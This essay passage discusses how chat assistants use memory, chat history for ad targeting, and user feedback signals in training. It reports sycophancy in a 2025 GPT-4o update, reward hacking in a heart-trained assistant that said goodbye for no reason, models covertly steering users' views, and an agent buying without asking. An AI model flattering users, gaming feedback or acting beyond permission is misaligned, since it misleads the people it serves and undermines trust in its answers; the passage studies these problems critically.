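Even an accurate memory of a user's preference can be harmful when an assistant applies it where it isn't relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who enjoys a lively home full of people and wants to buy something for a moody cat. With the preference in memory, the model became much more likely to use words such as "reunion" and "lively" when answering the question about the cat. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether models can avoid using stored preferences that don't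 suit the task or the recipient, and reports misapplication rates as high as 86 percent.

Preferences can also expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, notes that preference benchmarks usually reward a model for following a preference more closely. It found none that credits a model for correctly declining to apply a preference the user once held. An assistant that scored well on such benchmarks might therefore keep bringing up cooling systems long after Ana had her explanation. The survey gives a more serious example, in which an assistant treats a liking for fast checkout, built up over many conversations, as permission to buy things without asking.

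### Chats that choose ads and posts

Meta (2025) announced in October that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalize the posts and ads they see, starting on December 16. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta compares such a chat to posting a video about hiking or liking a page about it. Nusca (2025) reports that more than a billion people were using Meta's assistant each month and that they couldn't opt out of the change.

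Comparing a chat to a click ignores most of what makes the chat more informative. A woman might ask about a hiking trail because her father hasn't come back from it. Her messages would make that clear, but a system that recorded only the topic would treat her like someone who had liked a page about hiking. Meta's announcement gives no figures for how accurately the company infers interests from chats.

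Meta says it won't use conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive topics to show people ads. That might cover Ben if he asks what chlorine does to the lungs, but probably not if he asks how old the tanks are. The promise covers only ads, so a conversation about his health might still affect the posts he sees.

ChatGPT now carries ads too. In August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the ads depend on the current conversation rather than past chats or memories. The same month, Teixeira (2026) reported in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* that ads in Brazil use people's history. The rules may differ by country or by a user's settings. In October, Osmundson (2026) described in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* a system in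 which a language model interprets a user's intent over several messages.

Reading several messages is better than matching a topic, because Ben's second message may reveal what his first one didn't. Choosing an ad also requires inferring less about him than ranking a feed does. An ad for a gas alarm might suit Ben well, and to choose it the system needs to know only that he has a use for one. A feed that treats his question as a like will send him more videos about the plant. *Reimagining advertising with AI* reports that OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which are sponsored by a business and talk with people who click its ad. If Ben asks a gas alarm company's agent whether his street is safe, the company would clearly benefit if he stayed worried.

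### Thumbs, hearts and agreeable answers

Companies also use people's reactions to train the assistant itself. Its language model writes responses, one or more reward signals rate them, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated ones more likely. One possible reward signal is whether users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside an answer. A thumbs-up is better evidence of approval than a question is, but it indicates only that the person approved of the answer when they read it.

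In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (overly eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model as flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Ben might well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirmed his suspicions about the tanks, and Dev to one that encouraged him to stay up for another video. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

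The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed once they were combined. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of each change, so the thumbs data was probably one cause among several.

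Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, largely because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers people regret, but someone who is wrong about the tanks may be satisfied for years with an assistant that agrees with them.

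*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures that OpenAI's account lacks, but for Meta's assistant and the heart button its users can click on a response. The researchers trained a model to predict which responses would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant, varying the weight given to these predictions and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

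| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one response in 1,000 initially received a heart, so a 28 percent increase means roughly 1.3 in 1,000. The assistant became more cheerful and, when training gave hearts the most weight, sometimes said goodbye for no reason, even repeatedly to the same person. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so training for hearts also rewarded saying goodbye.

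The researchers present hearts only as a practical stand-in for satisfaction. This has some support, since new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. But hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. If Ben gets a clear warning and leaves the house, he is unlikely to give it a heart first.

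### Complaints and follow-up questions

People press these buttons so rarely that researchers also look for feedback in what users type next. Liu and colleagues labeled the messages in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, correcting one, or asking for clarification. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on the labels. The language model GPT-4o-mini chose the right label only 49 percent of the time and detected about 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback.

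Counting a request for clarification as a complaint could penalize answers that make people curious. Suppose Ana reads a good explanation of a cooling system and asks what happens if the pump fails. The researchers' scheme treats an ordinary follow-up as no feedback and a request for something missing from the answer as negative feedback. Ana's question could be either, depending on whether she thinks the answer should have covered the pump, and she may not say.

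Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for complying with inappropriate requests, and some used praise to encourage it to go further. Treating all praise as approval during training would reward the model for complying with such requests.

The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint, and trained two small models on the results. Including the complaint raised scores on a set of short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered them on longer, harder questions in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions already stated clearly what the user wanted, so learning to look for unspoken wishes may have made the models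 follow the stated requests less closely.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had more success in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. By their count, users retried a request with some feedback in 26.5 percent of their WildChat messages and expressed praise in only 1.25 percent. They trained a small model on rewritten answers together with a summary of each user's preferences. In a study, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's about 73 percent of the time.

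Most of the gain came from filtering the data. A separate model discarded low-quality examples, including rewrites it rated worse than the original answer. On the main test of how well answers suited real users, training improved the score by 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. Much of the result therefore depends on automated choices about which complaints to learn from. The user summaries mostly described how people like their answers, such as brief or detailed, casual or formal. Chat logs are better evidence of these preferences than of people's opinions on the subject, since people often ask for a shorter answer but rarely mention whether they approve of, for example, chemical plants.

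Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the earlier mixed results underestimate feedback. They gave two models flawed answers to revise. Given real users' complaints, the larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases, up from 70 percent without them, and the smaller one in 53 percent, up from 26 percent. Yet when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge often preferred the revision made without it. Researchers who rely on such judges may therefore wrongly conclude that feedback is useless.

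That criticism is reasonable, but the figures for real conversations are approximate, because another automatic judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators. The experiment also tested revisions of single answers, not training. Only 48 percent of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If Chloe objects that the permit allows 40 tons and not 400, the correction should apply to everyone, but training on Ben's complaint, "Skip the chemistry, do I need to leave?", would make the assistant worse for Ana.

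Some researchers propose supplementing what people type with data on what they look at. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people reading an assistant's answers. With these data, predictions of which answers people preferred were 64 percent accurate, up from 55 percent without them. This is useful when people give no other feedback, but it has the same problem as other measures of attention, since a reader may look longest at a sentence that frightens them.

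### Asking why someone asked

An assistant can ask what a person means while helping them, which a video feed usually can't do. Asking "Do you want to know how a leak could happen, or what to do if there is one?" would distinguish Ana from Ben in a few seconds.

Asking users what they want isn't always worth the interruption. Suppose the right kind of answer is worth 10 to the user, the wrong kind is worth 4, and having to answer a question first reduces that value by 1. If the assistant is 70 percent sure that the user wants an explanation, explaining straight away is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. At 90 percent, explaining straight away is worth 9.4, so the assistant shouldn't ask. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of guessing wrong is above one in six.

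The assistant can often avoid the choice by answering both questions briefly. Everyone who asks how likely a leak is can use an accurate estimate, and a line about the town's warning system would help Ben without bothering the others much. The person's motive matters more when the software later decides what to save or recommend.

Training can also discourage assistants from asking questions. Both versions of Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions ended their responses with roughly half as many questions as the version trained without them. Han and colleagues counted questions such as "How can I help you further?", which few people would miss. But rewarding whatever people like at the end of a conversation may also penalize useful questions in the middle.

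Privacy is a harder problem, because the words that reveal a motive are often the most sensitive ones. Dash and colleagues trained models to rephrase messages before an assistant sees them, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94 percent of the rephrased messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But the rephrased question could come from a smoker, a worried parent or a student, so the assistant has less idea what would help. Rephrasing Ben's message would also remove the fact that he lives next door.

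Asking Ben why he wants to know would add his address and his fear to the record. The assistant could use his answer in that conversation and then discard it, which would protect him better than a promise not to use it for ads. Withholding personal details isn't complete protection either, since *DAIQ* (2025) shows that language models infer traits such as a user's gender from questions that contain no explicit evidence of them.

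Like a survey question, a clarifying question can be leading. "Are you worried about a leak?" might make Ana start worrying. "What would you like to do with the answer?" is more neutral but takes more effort to answer. A question that offers a few choices is easier to answer, provided that one of them is "just curious".

An assistant may also have a view of its own. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan and Fore (2026) tested six language models on contested questions. On public policy, three adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. Of the responses that argued against the user's position, 85 percent never mentioned that the model held a position. The study concerned advice, not clarifying questions, but the same tendencies could affect how an assistant words a question. They also increase the harm from wrongly guessing what the user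 believes. If an amplifying model assumed from Chloe's question about 400 tons that she believed the figure, it might give her arguments for the claim she was trying to rebut.

People could also show an assistant how to use what it knows about them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has users compare responses that draw on memories about them in different ways, and uses their choices to learn when a memory should affect an answer. Users judge how a memory is used in a particular case, so they can reject a joke about reunions in an answer about a cat without denying that they like company.

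The best time for an assistant to ask may be just before it saves a memory. In the conversations Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved one about every 11 turns, and a question each time would soon become tiresome. If it asked only about memories it had inferred or that had little support, it would ask about once every 50 turns, though it would have to recognize those cases. "Were those bands for you or for someone else?" would be a better question than "Should I remember that you like Nirvana?", because it's easy to say yes to the second without thinking.
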